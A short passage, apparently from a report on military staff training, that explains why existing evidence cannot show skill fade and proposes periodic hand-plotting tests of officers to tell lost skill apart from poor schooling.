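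Skills may still fade, but this evidence cannot show it because nobody recorded what these people could do beforehand. A headquarters could start such a record with little effort by having each new officer plot a set of radio reports by hand on arrival and again every three months. If an officer's scores fell over time, that would suggest lost skill, whereas a low first score would suggest that the schools had not taught the skill well.
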